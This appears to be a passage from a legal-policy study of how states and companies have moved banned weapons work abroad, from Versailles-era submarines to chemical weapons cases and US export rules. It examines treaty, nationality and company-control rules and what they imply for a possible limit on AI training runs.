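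The partnership became public in 1989. In June the *Washington Times* reported that South Africa was about to test a missile with Israeli help. On 5 July a rocket flew about 1,450 km from Overberg over the Indian Ocean. In October NBC News described an exchange between the two countries. As the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Missile Reported in Works* summarised the report, Israel received uranium for warheads and access to the test range, and South Africa received missile technology.

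The evidence for the missile technology is good. FAS cites US officials who confirmed that South Africa had built the rocket with technology from Israel, and the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* identifies the rocket as a version of Israel's Jericho-II. The uranium claim is more doubtful. The CIA's *New Information on South Africa's Nuclear Program* (1983) found no hard evidence of nuclear cooperation beyond a sale of depleted uranium in the mid-1970s, but it predates the NBC report by six years.

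Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, said there was "no truth" to the story, and South Africa refused to comment. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Israel's Missile Mystery* pointed out that Israel had banned only new contracts with South Africa, so work under older agreements might have continued. Israel also had diplomatic reasons for secrecy. A declassified CIA paper explains that it was trying to restore relations with black African states.

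Neither government has admitted to the missile cooperation, and when it ended is unclear. Apartheid ended with the elections of April 1994. South Africa joined the MTCR on 13 September 1995, agreeing to restrict the kind of technology it had once obtained in secret.

### The Syrian reactor

Syria was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows its members to build reactors. But Syria's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) required it to declare all its nuclear material and facilities and provide design information for new ones. Syria therefore broke its obligations by building a reactor in secret, whatever it meant to do with the plutonium.

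Much of what is public about North Korea's part in building Syria's reactor at al-Kibar comes from a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The officials said that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear work in about 1997, and that construction at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, began in about 2001. The reactor closely resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon, a type that no other country had built for 35 years. When a reporter asked what North Korea wanted, the officials answered "cash". They had considered whether North Korea was moving its own plutonium production abroad, but concluded that the reactor was meant for Syria.

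American intelligence took years to identify the building. By 2003 analysts thought the contacts were nuclear, and in 2005 they learned of a joint project in the region. Satellite images then showed a large building with no power lines or visible cooling system. Thin outer walls and a false roof disguised its shape. In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some from inside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in these photographs to the satellite images. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only medium confidence, at that point, that North Koreans were helping at the site. They had low confidence that the reactor was for weapons, because they had not found the rest of a weapons programme.

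Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel, and Syria demolished the remains a month later. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) recounts how Syria denied everything for years and obstructed the IAEA's investigation. The IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011 and reported it to the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) expected no action from the Council because Russia and China had voted against the finding.

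Inspectors got full access only after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In 2026 they confirmed that the building had been a reactor and that Syria had made fuel for it. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* (2026), they also saw workers unearth 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. Murphy (2026) reported in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* that IAEA head Rafael Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" but said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". On 9 September 2026 the board voted unanimously to close the case.

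### When a state is responsible for work in a partner country

Some treaty duties, like the Versailles ban on a German air force, apply wherever the state acts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. If these words had bound Germany in the 1920s, its gas tests at Tomka, in the Soviet Union, would have breached them regardless of what the Soviet Union had agreed to.

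A more general rule covers states that help each other break the law. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit an internationally wrongful act. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the rule is customary law, so it applies without a treaty. Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, identifies four conditions:

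- The state must give actual help, which can include the use of its territory.
- The help must contribute significantly to the wrongful act, though the act need not depend on it.
- The state must know, or be virtually certain, that the other will act unlawfully. It does not have to want this. Deliberately ignoring credible evidence is enough, but merely failing to find out is not.
- The act must also be wrongful if the helping state did it.

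States have been accused of complicity in what other countries did on their territory. In 1956 the Soviet Union made this accusation against West Germany and Turkey because the United States had launched balloons from there. In 1998 Sudan was accused of letting Iraqi technicians use its installations for steps in making nerve gas, which Iraq denied.

A host that never accepted the limit is usually not responsible under Article 16 for helping a state that did, because the fourth condition protects it. The Soviet Union could therefore help Germany evade the Treaty of Versailles without becoming responsible for Germany's breach. The state that accepted the limit can also avoid responsibility under Article 16 if it only pays for work that an unbound partner carries out, because the partner commits no wrongful act for it to assist. A treaty can close this gap by forbidding its parties from helping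 anyone do the prohibited work, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

North Korea's legal position changed while the Syrian reactor was being built. Until it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, it had safeguards obligations much like Syria's, so there was a reasonable case against it under Article 16. Afterwards it could argue that building a secret reactor would no longer be wrongful for North Korea itself. In October 2006 the Security Council banned it from exporting nuclear equipment, which made any later shipment a breach in its own right. The US officials described a cargo that probably went to the reactor in 2006, but did not give the month. Israel's case is simpler, because any transfer that Resolution 418 prohibited would have breached Israel's own obligations. The governments behind Condor II broke no treaty by working together.

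Even a strong claim may not reach a court, because the International Court of Justice will not rule on an assisting state's responsibility if it would first have to judge another state that has not consented to the case.

Article 16 also covers only help to states. State C therefore does not become responsible under it by hosting Firm F's training run, unless the company's conduct is legally attributable to another state. If C has joined the agreement, however, the run may put C in breach of its own obligations.

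### Why hosts agreed and what stopped them

The host governments were hard to dissuade because they wanted the weapons or the technology for themselves. Argentina was building its own missile, South Africa was under an embargo and had few other suppliers, and Syria was buying a reactor. North Korea, the one partner that apparently wanted only money, was supplying the technology.

Controls on suppliers slowed the work without stopping it. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that later inspected Iraq, found that the MTCR had affected Iraq's joint missile project but equipment kept arriving despite trade restrictions. Diplomatic pressure achieved little while the governments applying it had other priorities, as the SNIA sanction showed. Argentina gave up the project after it lost Iraq's money, found technology harder to buy and received an American offer. These pressures overlapped, so it is hard to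 say which mattered most. Menem's willingness to confront the air force was probably necessary too.

Bombing stopped the Syrian reactor overnight but did not make the government cooperate. Assad's officials destroyed evidence, and the fuel stayed hidden for almost nineteen years. A new government also preceded Argentina's cancellation and South Africa's entry into the MTCR. Three cases cannot establish a rule, especially since all three came to light. Partnerships that stayed secret may have ended differently or may still be going on.

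### AI partnerships between governments

No documented AI partnership between governments closely resembles these cases. No treaty yet limits the size of training runs, so governments have no such limit to evade by working in a partner country. The large data-center campus in Abu Dhabi that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025 has a similar division of labour, with American companies supplying chips and expertise and the Emirates supplying land, power and money. But the US government supported the project openly, and American companies may do the same work at home.

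## Law that follows people: nationals working abroad

A state that bans a type of weapons work can regulate any of its nationals who work as engineers on a foreign project, even if the partner government keeps inspectors out. The Treaty of Versailles made limited use of nationality as a basis for regulation, covering Germans who joined or trained foreign forces. Later weapons treaties went further, and one expressly requires governments to make it a crime for their nationals to do banned weapons work abroad.

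### What the two weapons treaties require

The clearest duty to apply criminal law to nationals abroad is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures* reproduces its Article VII. Paragraph 1(a) requires each party to forbid "natural and legal persons" on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing what the Convention forbids states to do, and to back the ban with criminal law. Natural persons are human beings, and legal persons are mostly companies. Paragraph 1(c) extends the criminal law to prohibited acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

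Paragraph 1(c) does not mention legal persons. If a company sends its chemist abroad to make nerve gas, the home state must be able to prosecute the chemist, but not necessarily the company, for what they do there. A foreigner who has lived in a country for twenty years is subject to its ban there, but the Convention does not require the ban to apply to him abroad. The paragraph does cover dual nationals, because it does not require the nationality to be a person's only one. If both of their states are parties, both must cover them.

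The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is vague about nationals working abroad. Article IV, as printed by the National Academies Press, requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The article does not mention nationals or criminal law.

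"Control anywhere" clearly covers a laboratory that a state runs on a base abroad. "Under its jurisdiction" less clearly covers a citizen who takes a job in another country's laboratory. Read broadly, the phrase covers every legal ground a state has for regulating someone, including nationality. Read narrowly, it refers to places, as the words on either side of it do. Review conferences have since encouraged parties to cover their nationals abroad where their constitutions allow it, which would hardly have been necessary if everyone had accepted the broad reading.

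| Who acts, and where | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the party's territory | Must cover | Must cover |
| Anyone at a site abroad that the party controls | Must not permit | Must cover |
| A national elsewhere abroad | Must cover | Depends on "jurisdiction" |
| A dual national elsewhere abroad | Must cover | Depends on "jurisdiction" |
| A company from the party, elsewhere abroad | May cover | Depends on "jurisdiction" |
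| A foreign resident of the party, elsewhere abroad | No duty | Probably no duty |

In April 2004, after investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's trade in nuclear technology, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which also binds UN members that are not party to the two treaties. Each member must adopt and enforce effective laws against any "non-State actor" who makes, acquires, transfers or uses nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against accomplices and financiers. The term covers both companies and individuals.

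Resolution 1540 does not tell states to apply these laws to their nationals abroad. It also defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A scientist working for a foreign government's weapons programme could therefore argue that the resolution does not cover him. His home state has a better case against him under a law modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no such exception.

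### How states wrote the duty into law

US laws on biological and chemical weapons apply to American nationals abroad. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2017), section 175 of title 18, makes it a crime to develop or possess such weapons or to knowingly help a foreign state do so, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It applies to offences committed abroad "by or against a national of the United States". Section 229, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities*, sets similar rules for chemical weapons, but also covers attacks abroad on US government property and bans assisting or inducing anyone else to commit the offence. "National" here means a citizen or someone who owes the country permanent allegiance, which ordinarily excludes foreign permanent residents.

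Britain went beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention by also banning companies' acts abroad. Section 3 of its Chemical Weapons Act 1996 extends the ban in section 2 to acts abroad by UK nationals, Scottish partnerships and bodies incorporated in any part of the United Kingdom. "National" covers six kinds of British status, some of which carry no right to live in Britain. Ministers could add companies from the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man and the colonies, and did so for Jersey, an offshore centre, in the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998*. The section does not cover subsidiaries registered in foreign countries.

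The difference between the two treaties had practical results in Britain. The *Biological Weapons Act 1974*, which Parliament passed to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, did not cover British people working abroad until Parliament amended it on 14 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. For nearly 28 years, a British microbiologist could have made biological weapons in a foreign laboratory without breaking the main British law against them. The same gap in a law on chemical weapons would have breached the Chemical Weapons Convention.

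Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention still have not fully extended their criminal law to their nationals abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, asks parties every year what laws they have. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 132 of the 193 parties had made this extension in full by July 2025, and nine had made it in part. The other 52 had reported no such provision, 28 years after the treaty took effect. The number of full extensions was 122 in 2013, so it has grown by less than one a year.

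The true number could be higher or lower, because governments report on themselves. Only 136 answered in 2025, and the OPCW generally carried forward old entries for the rest. Some governments admit they lack a complete overview of their own laws on the subject. Some states with legislation also have this gap. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) shows that Bahrain, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ecuador and Honduras had full bans and penalties at home but did not extend them to nationals abroad. The OPCW's test also covers only natural persons, so nobody can tell from these figures how many parties cover their companies.

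### Rabta and the change in German law

West Germany saw the consequences of such a gap when its firms helped build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, about 45 miles south of Tripoli. The main contractor was Imhausen-Chemie, run by Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen. TIME's *West Germany The Wages of Death* describes a $150 million contract from 1984, supposedly for pharmaceuticals and insecticides, and a dummy company Hippenstiel-Imhausen set up in Hong Kong to handle it.

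A court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years in prison in June 1990. He was charged with export violations and tax evasion because West German law had no offence that better fitted what he had done. According to TIME, he said he had realised soon after taking the contract that the plant was for nerve gas, but JTA's *West German Gets Five Year Sentence for Helping Libya with Chemical Plant* reports that he confessed to the illegal sales and would not say whether he knew their purpose. The judge told him that he had known the purpose of the sales.

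Three of his staff received lighter sentences in October 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. The chief chemist, Eugen Lang, got 16 months and a fine of more than $100,000, an engineer got 14 months, and another designer got a suspended sentence. At his trial, Lang produced a check for 225,000 marks, which he called his bonus from the "unlawful Rabta project", and said he was giving it away (JTA, *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*).

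Both charges against Hippenstiel-Imhausen depended on links to German territory. He had exported equipment, chemicals and know-how from the country and hidden the profits from its tax office. A German chemist who simply moved to Libya to work at Rabta might have done neither.

The government closed that gap within months. A White House report in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq Special Weapons* (1991) lists the steps. In July 1990 Germany began to require licences for its nationals' work on weapons development and production. In August it also required licences for Germans working on foreign missile projects, as German engineers had done in Condor II, and advised them to stop. An October 1990 law set a maximum prison sentence of 15 years for helping to produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, including acts by Germans abroad. The maximum for ordinary violations of the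 foreign trade law rose from three years to ten. In a paper for the Bundestag, the government condemned the role of some German companies and individuals and said it had learned the necessary lessons.

Germany's current *Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz*, as reproduced by lexmea, applies its chemical and biological weapons offences to acts by Germans abroad "unabhängig vom Recht des Tatorts" (regardless of the law where the act takes place). Many states punish their nationals for acts abroad only if the host country also criminalizes the act. The German law drops this condition, under which nationals could evade a treaty's limits by moving the work to a non-party state that allowed it.

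Section 5 of the *War Weapons Control Act* lets employees produce or broker conventional weapons without their own licence, because the duty to hold one falls on their employer. This exemption covers only licensing, so the ban on chemical and biological weapons still applies to employees.

### Van Anraat: a seller who hid in the buyer's country

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than a thousand tons of thiodiglycol during its war with Iran in the 1980s. The chemical has civilian uses, but Iraq turned it into mustard gas. He bought it mainly in the United States and Japan. Italian police arrested him in Milan in 1989 at American request, but he was free after about two months and went to Iraq, where he lived until the invasion of 2003. He then returned to the Netherlands, where police arrested him in December 2004.

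The Chemical Weapons Convention did not exist when he made the sales, so prosecutors charged him with complicity in war crimes and in genocide. In December 2005 the district court in The Hague acquitted him of complicity in genocide because it could not establish that he had known of the Iraqi leaders' genocidal intent toward the Kurds. It convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007. In 2009 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction but cut the sentence by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint the next year.

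The Dutch courts tried a man who had done most of his business abroad, with goods that were not Dutch. Their jurisdiction was uncontroversial because he was a Dutch national, although Dutch law also allowed courts to try some foreigners for war crimes. But the prosecutors had to show that Iraq had gassed people and that he had known what his chemical was for. A law like Germany's of 1990 would have let them prosecute him for helping to make the weapons, whether or not anyone had used them. Neither kind of law could have been enforced against him during the fourteen years he spent in Baghdad.

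### Basson: planned at home, done abroad

Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran Project Coast, apartheid South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons programme. His trial in Pretoria opened in October 1999 on more than sixty charges, including murder, fraud and drug offences. Six of the charges accused him of conspiring in South Africa to murder people abroad, among them prisoners in Namibia whom the army had allegedly drugged and thrown into the sea from aircraft.

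The judge dismissed those six charges before hearing evidence on them. In his view, the conspiracy statute covered only plots to commit crimes that South African courts could try, which excluded murders committed abroad. In April 2002 he acquitted Basson of the remaining charges. The Supreme Court of Appeal ruled against the prosecution, but in September 2005 the Constitutional Court held that the judge had been wrong about the six charges. It found a real and substantial link to South Africa because the conspirators had made their plans there, mostly as members of its armed forces. The prosecutors were free to charge Basson again but decided not to, citing the rule against trying someone twice for the same offence.

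The Constitutional Court's reasoning rests more on territory than on nationality, and it would fit the case of a company whose managers plan a foreign project at headquarters. The ruling came six years too late to affect Basson's trial. A statute covering acts by South African nationals "anywhere" would have left much less to argue about, but South Africa had no such law for these acts when they took place.

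### The American rule on "US persons"

The United States applies the same idea to technical work that is legal in the country where it happens. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly control goods, software and technology but include one section that controls what people do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* (2011) already required licences for some involvement in foreign nuclear, missile and other weapons projects. In January 2021, BIS added foreign military intelligence, relying on a 2018 statute that requires the President to control what US persons do in these fields.

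The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, as in force in August 2026, bars US persons from giving unlicensed "support" to such projects. Support includes moving goods between two foreign countries, even goods with no American content, and "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist the project. The EAR define US persons as citizens, permanent residents, certain refugees, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. This definition covers the residents and companies that Article VII(1)(c) of the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves out.

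In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to computer chips. The 2018 statute does not list chips among the activities it covers, so BIS gave notice that some chip work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that advanced chips run the computers that help design such weapons. US persons now need a licence to ship or service equipment that they know a Chinese-owned plant will use to make advanced chips, even if the EAR does not cover the equipment. The same applies to plants in Macau and in other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS presumes it will refuse most applications.

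The rule affected staff almost immediately, without prosecutors having to bring a case. Within days, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its US employees to stop serving customers in China. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese plants. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who all had to work out whether they could keep their jobs. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, and few engineers or employers wanted to test the limits of a new rule.

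BIS then narrowed the rule. It now applies to people who authorise a shipment, deliver the goods or service the equipment, but not to those doing clerical work such as arranging transport or preparing financial documents. Since October 2023 it has also exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from China or another listed country owns a majority. The United States gave up this control over some of its own nationals to spare its allies' companies. An American technician can therefore service a machine in a Chinese plant for a Dutch employer, subject to whatever other controls apply, but would need a licence to do the same work for a Chinese employer.

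It is hard to say how much the rule slowed China's chip industry, because BIS restricted the equipment at the same time. Huawei was selling a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor by August 2023. The rule clearly changed where Americans worked, but Chinese companies may have been able to replace them.

In May 2025 BIS applied the same reasoning to AI. It warned that US persons may need a licence to support the training of a model for a Chinese company if they know the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The control depends on the model's end use, so a large commercial training run would not trigger it.

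### Ways out of a nationality rule

Much of the evidence may be in a country that won't hand it over. Article VII(2) of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges parties to give each other legal assistance, but a host country outside the convention has no such duty. Successful prosecutions have tended to rely on records at home or on help from a third country. The prosecutors in Mannheim could use German company and tax records. Switzerland arrested and extradited Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had supplied equipment for a uranium-enrichment programme. He was sentenced to five and a half years after a plea bargain, described in Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. AI work may be easier to document than a chemical plant, because the engineers' messages, pay and code often pass through the company's systems at home. If the engineers control the training run remotely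 from their own country, that country can also regulate them on territorial grounds.

People can also change their nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, was an American citizen when the chip rule took effect, but by 2025 his company listed him as Chinese. Giving up US citizenship takes a person outside the rule for future work, unless he is still a US person on other grounds, but doesn't excuse what he did before. He generally needs a second nationality first, and he may lose the right to live where his family is. Some senior people will accept this for a company they own, but a whole engineering team seems unlikely to do so for a single project.

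A state may still have jurisdiction over a former national on other grounds. A German court convicted Sahib Haddad, an Iraqi-born businessman with an American passport who lived in Jordan, of breaking German export law over drilling machines bound for Iraq. Bulgaria had extradited him, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Court Sentences American in Arms-Related Deal With Iraq*. Germany could prosecute him regardless of his citizenship because it had jurisdiction over the shipment.

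The hardest case for a nationality rule is a project that doesn't need the state's nationals. Laws against assistance help somewhat. A section of a British statute of 2001, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Assisting or inducing certain weapons-related acts overseas* (2001), makes it an offence to help or incite a foreigner to do abroad what would be a weapons crime for a British person. A British manager therefore can't escape liability by hiring only foreign chemists. But such laws still require someone from the regulating state to be involved. If the owners, managers and engineers are all foreign, the state has to regulate something else, such as the equipment or the customers.

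How much a nationality rule would hinder offshore AI development depends on how scarce the necessary skills are. Researchers who can run a very large training job without wasting months of computing time are much rarer than data center technicians, and many of them come from or work in a few countries. A nationality rule could therefore be a real obstacle to a company that has just moved abroad, and less of one as it trains local staff.

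If State A's statute copies Article VII(1)(c), Firm F's engineers commit an offence by working on the unlicensed run, even in State C, where the work may be legal. State A can arrest them when they come home, but State C will probably refuse to extradite them if the work is not a crime there. The statute does not cover the subsidiary in State B or any foreign engineers it hires, although a rule like the British one on assistance would still apply to the nationals of State A who hired them.

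## Law that follows companies: incorporation, ownership and control

A state that regulates its nationals abroad has to decide which companies count as nationals. In July 1922 three German shipyards founded a submarine design office and registered it as a Dutch company, NV Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). The German navy, which the Treaty of Versailles barred from having submarines, secretly funded the company. Its technical director, Hans Techel, had headed submarine design at one of the three yards.

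IvS designed submarines for foreign customers, and foreign yards built them. A Rotterdam yard built two for Turkey in 1927. A yard in Turku, Finland, built four between 1927 and 1933, and a yard in Cádiz built one in 1930 that Spain turned down and Turkey eventually bought. The contracts allowed IvS staff to help choose and train the crews and to take part in the trials, so German engineers and former naval officers learned how the boats performed at sea. One of the Finnish boats, CV 707, was the prototype of the German Type II. On 18 June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again, and the first Type II entered service eleven days later.

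### Why the treaty did not stop IvS

Under Article 191 of the treaty, as printed in the State Department's *Naval clauses*, the construction or acquisition of any submarine "shall be forbidden in Germany". On its wording, the article did not apply to the yards in other countries that built the submarines, or to design work, even in Germany. IvS took advantage of being able to design in Germany, since its managers worked from Kiel until 1925 and its parent companies' German yards did design work for it.

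The Dutch registration helped against articles that had no such territorial limit. Article 190 forbade Germany to build or acquire warships, wherever they were built, except to replace the few it was allowed. Article 170 banned making war material for foreign countries. If the three shipyards had signed the contracts with foreign navies themselves, the Allies could have argued that German companies were supplying those navies with war material. But the navies signed with a Dutch company, and the Netherlands was not a party to the treaty. This defence was weakest for CV 707, which IvS had ordered itself and Finland did not buy until 1936. An Allied lawyer could have called it a German submarine built through a front company. The crew training was also hard to reconcile with Germany's promise in Article 179 to stop its nationals from leaving to train foreign forces.

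The treaty's drafters knew how to cover companies based on who controlled them, regardless of where they were registered. Article 297 let the Allies seize property in their territories that belonged to German nationals "or companies controlled by them", but the naval clauses did not use the same words.

### Four tests of a company's nationality

IvS was Dutch or German depending on the test.

| Test | What decides it | Result for IvS |
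|---|---|---|
| Registration | The state under whose law the founders created the company | Dutch |
| Headquarters | The place from which its managers run it | German until 1925, then Dutch |
| Majority ownership | The nationality of whoever holds most of the shares | German |
| Actual control | The nationality of whoever makes its main decisions | German |

Britain and the United States have traditionally determined a company's nationality by where it is registered, while several continental European states have used the location of its headquarters, or "real seat". Both are fairly easy to check, but a company can change the result by re-registering elsewhere or moving its head office. Majority ownership and actual control, which lawyers loosely group together as the control test, are harder to disguise by moving an office.

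The registration test follows from the idea that a company is a separate legal person. In a 1993 report for the Institut de Droit International, Andreas Lowenfeld cites the English case of Mr Salomon, who owned 20,001 of his company's 20,007 shares. After the company failed, the House of Lords held in 1896 that the business belonged to the company, so its creditors could not pursue Salomon for its debts.

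In 1916 the same court looked beyond a company's registration to who controlled it. Continental Tyre was an English company, but Germans held all but one of its shares. The judges accepted that a company registered in England could have enemy character if the people in control of it were enemies. They thus set aside the registration test in wartime, when the purpose of the law was to keep money from Germany. A state may use different tests for debts and security.

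### What *Barcelona Traction* decided

The leading international case on company nationality concerned Barcelona Traction, an electricity company registered in Toronto in 1911 that supplied Catalonia through subsidiaries. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium said that Belgians held most of the shares, chiefly through a company called Sidro, and sued Spain on their behalf.

In February 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that Spain's alleged wrongs had injured the company, and that the right to make a claim for a company belonged to the state where it was incorporated and had its registered office. That state was Canada, which had stopped pursuing the case years earlier. The Court found no general acceptance of a test that would instead assign a company to the state with which it had a genuine connection. It added that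 Barcelona Traction also had close links with Canada, because it had kept its accounts and share register there.

The Court feared confusion if every shareholder's state could make its own claim, especially as shares frequently change hands. It accepted that the law may look behind a company in some circumstances, such as to prevent fraud or deal with enemy property in wartime.

The judgment concerned diplomatic protection, a state's right to make a claim against another state for harm to its nationals. It did not decide which states may regulate a company. It makes sense to let only one state claim on a company's behalf, since otherwise the defendant might have to pay several times for the same harm. Regulation is different because states' powers to regulate often overlap.

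The case still makes it harder for a state to claim a foreign-registered subsidiary as its own national. The European Communities relied on it to make this point in *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982). They conceded that the case was about diplomatic protection but argued that it reflected "a general principle of international law". This stretches the judgment somewhat, but the argument has some force because there is no generally accepted alternative test.

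### *Fruehauf*: a French court takes over the subsidiary

The American company Fruehauf Corporation owned two-thirds of the shares in Fruehauf-France, which made truck trailers, and controlled five of the eight seats on its board. In December 1964 Fruehauf-France agreed to supply equipment to the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to export it to China. The US Treasury banned trade with China, and its rules covered any foreign company that Americans owned or controlled. In January 1965 the Treasury ordered Fruehauf Corporation to stop the contract.

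The parent told Fruehauf-France to cancel, but Berliet refused to release it and threatened to sue. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet bought 40 percent of Fruehauf-France's exports, the damages would have exceeded five million francs, and more than 600 people might have lost their jobs. The French directors, who were in the minority, sued the company and its American directors.

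The commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and carry out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 1965. It relied on *abus de droit*, the French doctrine against abusing a legal right. Majority shareholders normally decide what a company does, and French judges are reluctant to overrule them. But the American directors wanted to cancel the contract to avoid personal liability under American law, even though cancelling could ruin the company. The court put the company's interests first. It decided the case under French company law and did not rule on whether the United States had jurisdiction.

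The Treasury did not punish the parent or its directors, reasoning that Fruehauf-France had not been under American control while the administrator was in charge. A host state can therefore defeat a foreign rule based on control by taking control of the subsidiary away from the parent, at least for a time.

The result depended heavily on the French directors. If the parent had owned all the shares and appointed the whole board, nobody inside the company would have had much reason to sue. Berliet could still have sued for breach of contract, as a customer did in the next major dispute.

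### The Siberian pipeline and *Sensor*

After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a gas pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, even for goods with no American content. The ban also covered foreign companies that used American technology under licence, a legal ground separate from ownership or control. The Commerce Department estimated that the new rules affected about seven subsidiaries and thirteen licensees (Perlow 1983, *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*). The rules applied even to contracts the companies had already signed.

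One of the subsidiaries was Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, Sensor had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones (instruments that detect ground vibrations) for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor then said the embargo prevented delivery, and the buyer sued in The Hague.

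The Dutch court ruled for the buyer in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). Dutch law governed the contract, but a Dutch court could sometimes take account of another state's mandatory rules. The judge therefore examined whether international law allowed the United States to make this one, and considered three possible grounds:

- **Nationality.** Sensor was registered and based in the Netherlands. Under a 1956 treaty between the two countries, each had to recognise companies formed under the other's law as companies of that other country. The United States therefore could not treat Sensor as American because of its owner.
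- **Protection of the state.** The embargo served American foreign policy. The judge did not accept that this was the kind of essential security interest that the protective principle covers.
- **Effects.** The judge could not see how a Dutch company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects in the United States.

A Dutch court of first instance, in urgent proceedings, ordered Sensor to deliver. The ruling did not bind the United States, and it left open what would happen to the parent company there. But unlike the French judges in the Fruehauf case, the Dutch judge dealt directly with the international legal question and rejected ownership as a sufficient basis for the American order.

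Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Dallas company, fared worse in its dispute. It had promised compressors to the Soviet Union, and its parent relayed the American order to stop. The French government then issued a requisition order requiring it to finish and deliver them. On 26 August 1982, dockworkers loaded the compressors onto a ship under police supervision. The same day, the US Commerce Department barred Dresser-France from any transaction involving American goods or technical data. Perlow reports that the Commerce Secretary estimated such orders would cost each of four companies, including Dresser-France, between $75 million and $600 million in lost sales over three years. American companies stood to lose about $600 million.

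Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. He said the allies had reached substantial agreement on trade with the Soviet bloc, although France denied being a party to it. The United States could hurt Dresser-France because the company needed American supplies. The same penalty would have done little to a subsidiary that bought nothing from the United States, even if Americans owned all of it.

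### Giving the order to the parent

A home state can regulate a foreign subsidiary without treating it as a national by ordering the parent company, which is on the state's own territory, to make the subsidiary comply. In his report for the Institut de Droit International, Lowenfeld avoids calling such orders "extraterritorial" because they are, at least in the first instance, territorial. He divides them into orders that merely burden the company, such as common accounting rules, orders that may conflict with the host state's law, and orders that do conflict with it. The last group includes an order to stop a subsidiary from performing a contract that its host state wants it to perform.

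The American Law Institute, a body of US lawyers and judges, said in its 1987 *Restatement* of foreign relations law that a state may not ordinarily regulate foreign companies just because its nationals own them. In exceptional cases it may do so through either the parent or the subsidiary, depending on factors such as whether the rule serves a major national interest, whether it can work only if it covers subsidiaries, and whether it conflicts with the host state's law. A limit on AI training would have a reasonable claim under the first two factors, since a company could otherwise avoid the limit by setting up a foreign subsidiary. The third would depend on the host state, which would be in a weaker position to object if it had no rule on training than if it had ordered the work to go ahead.

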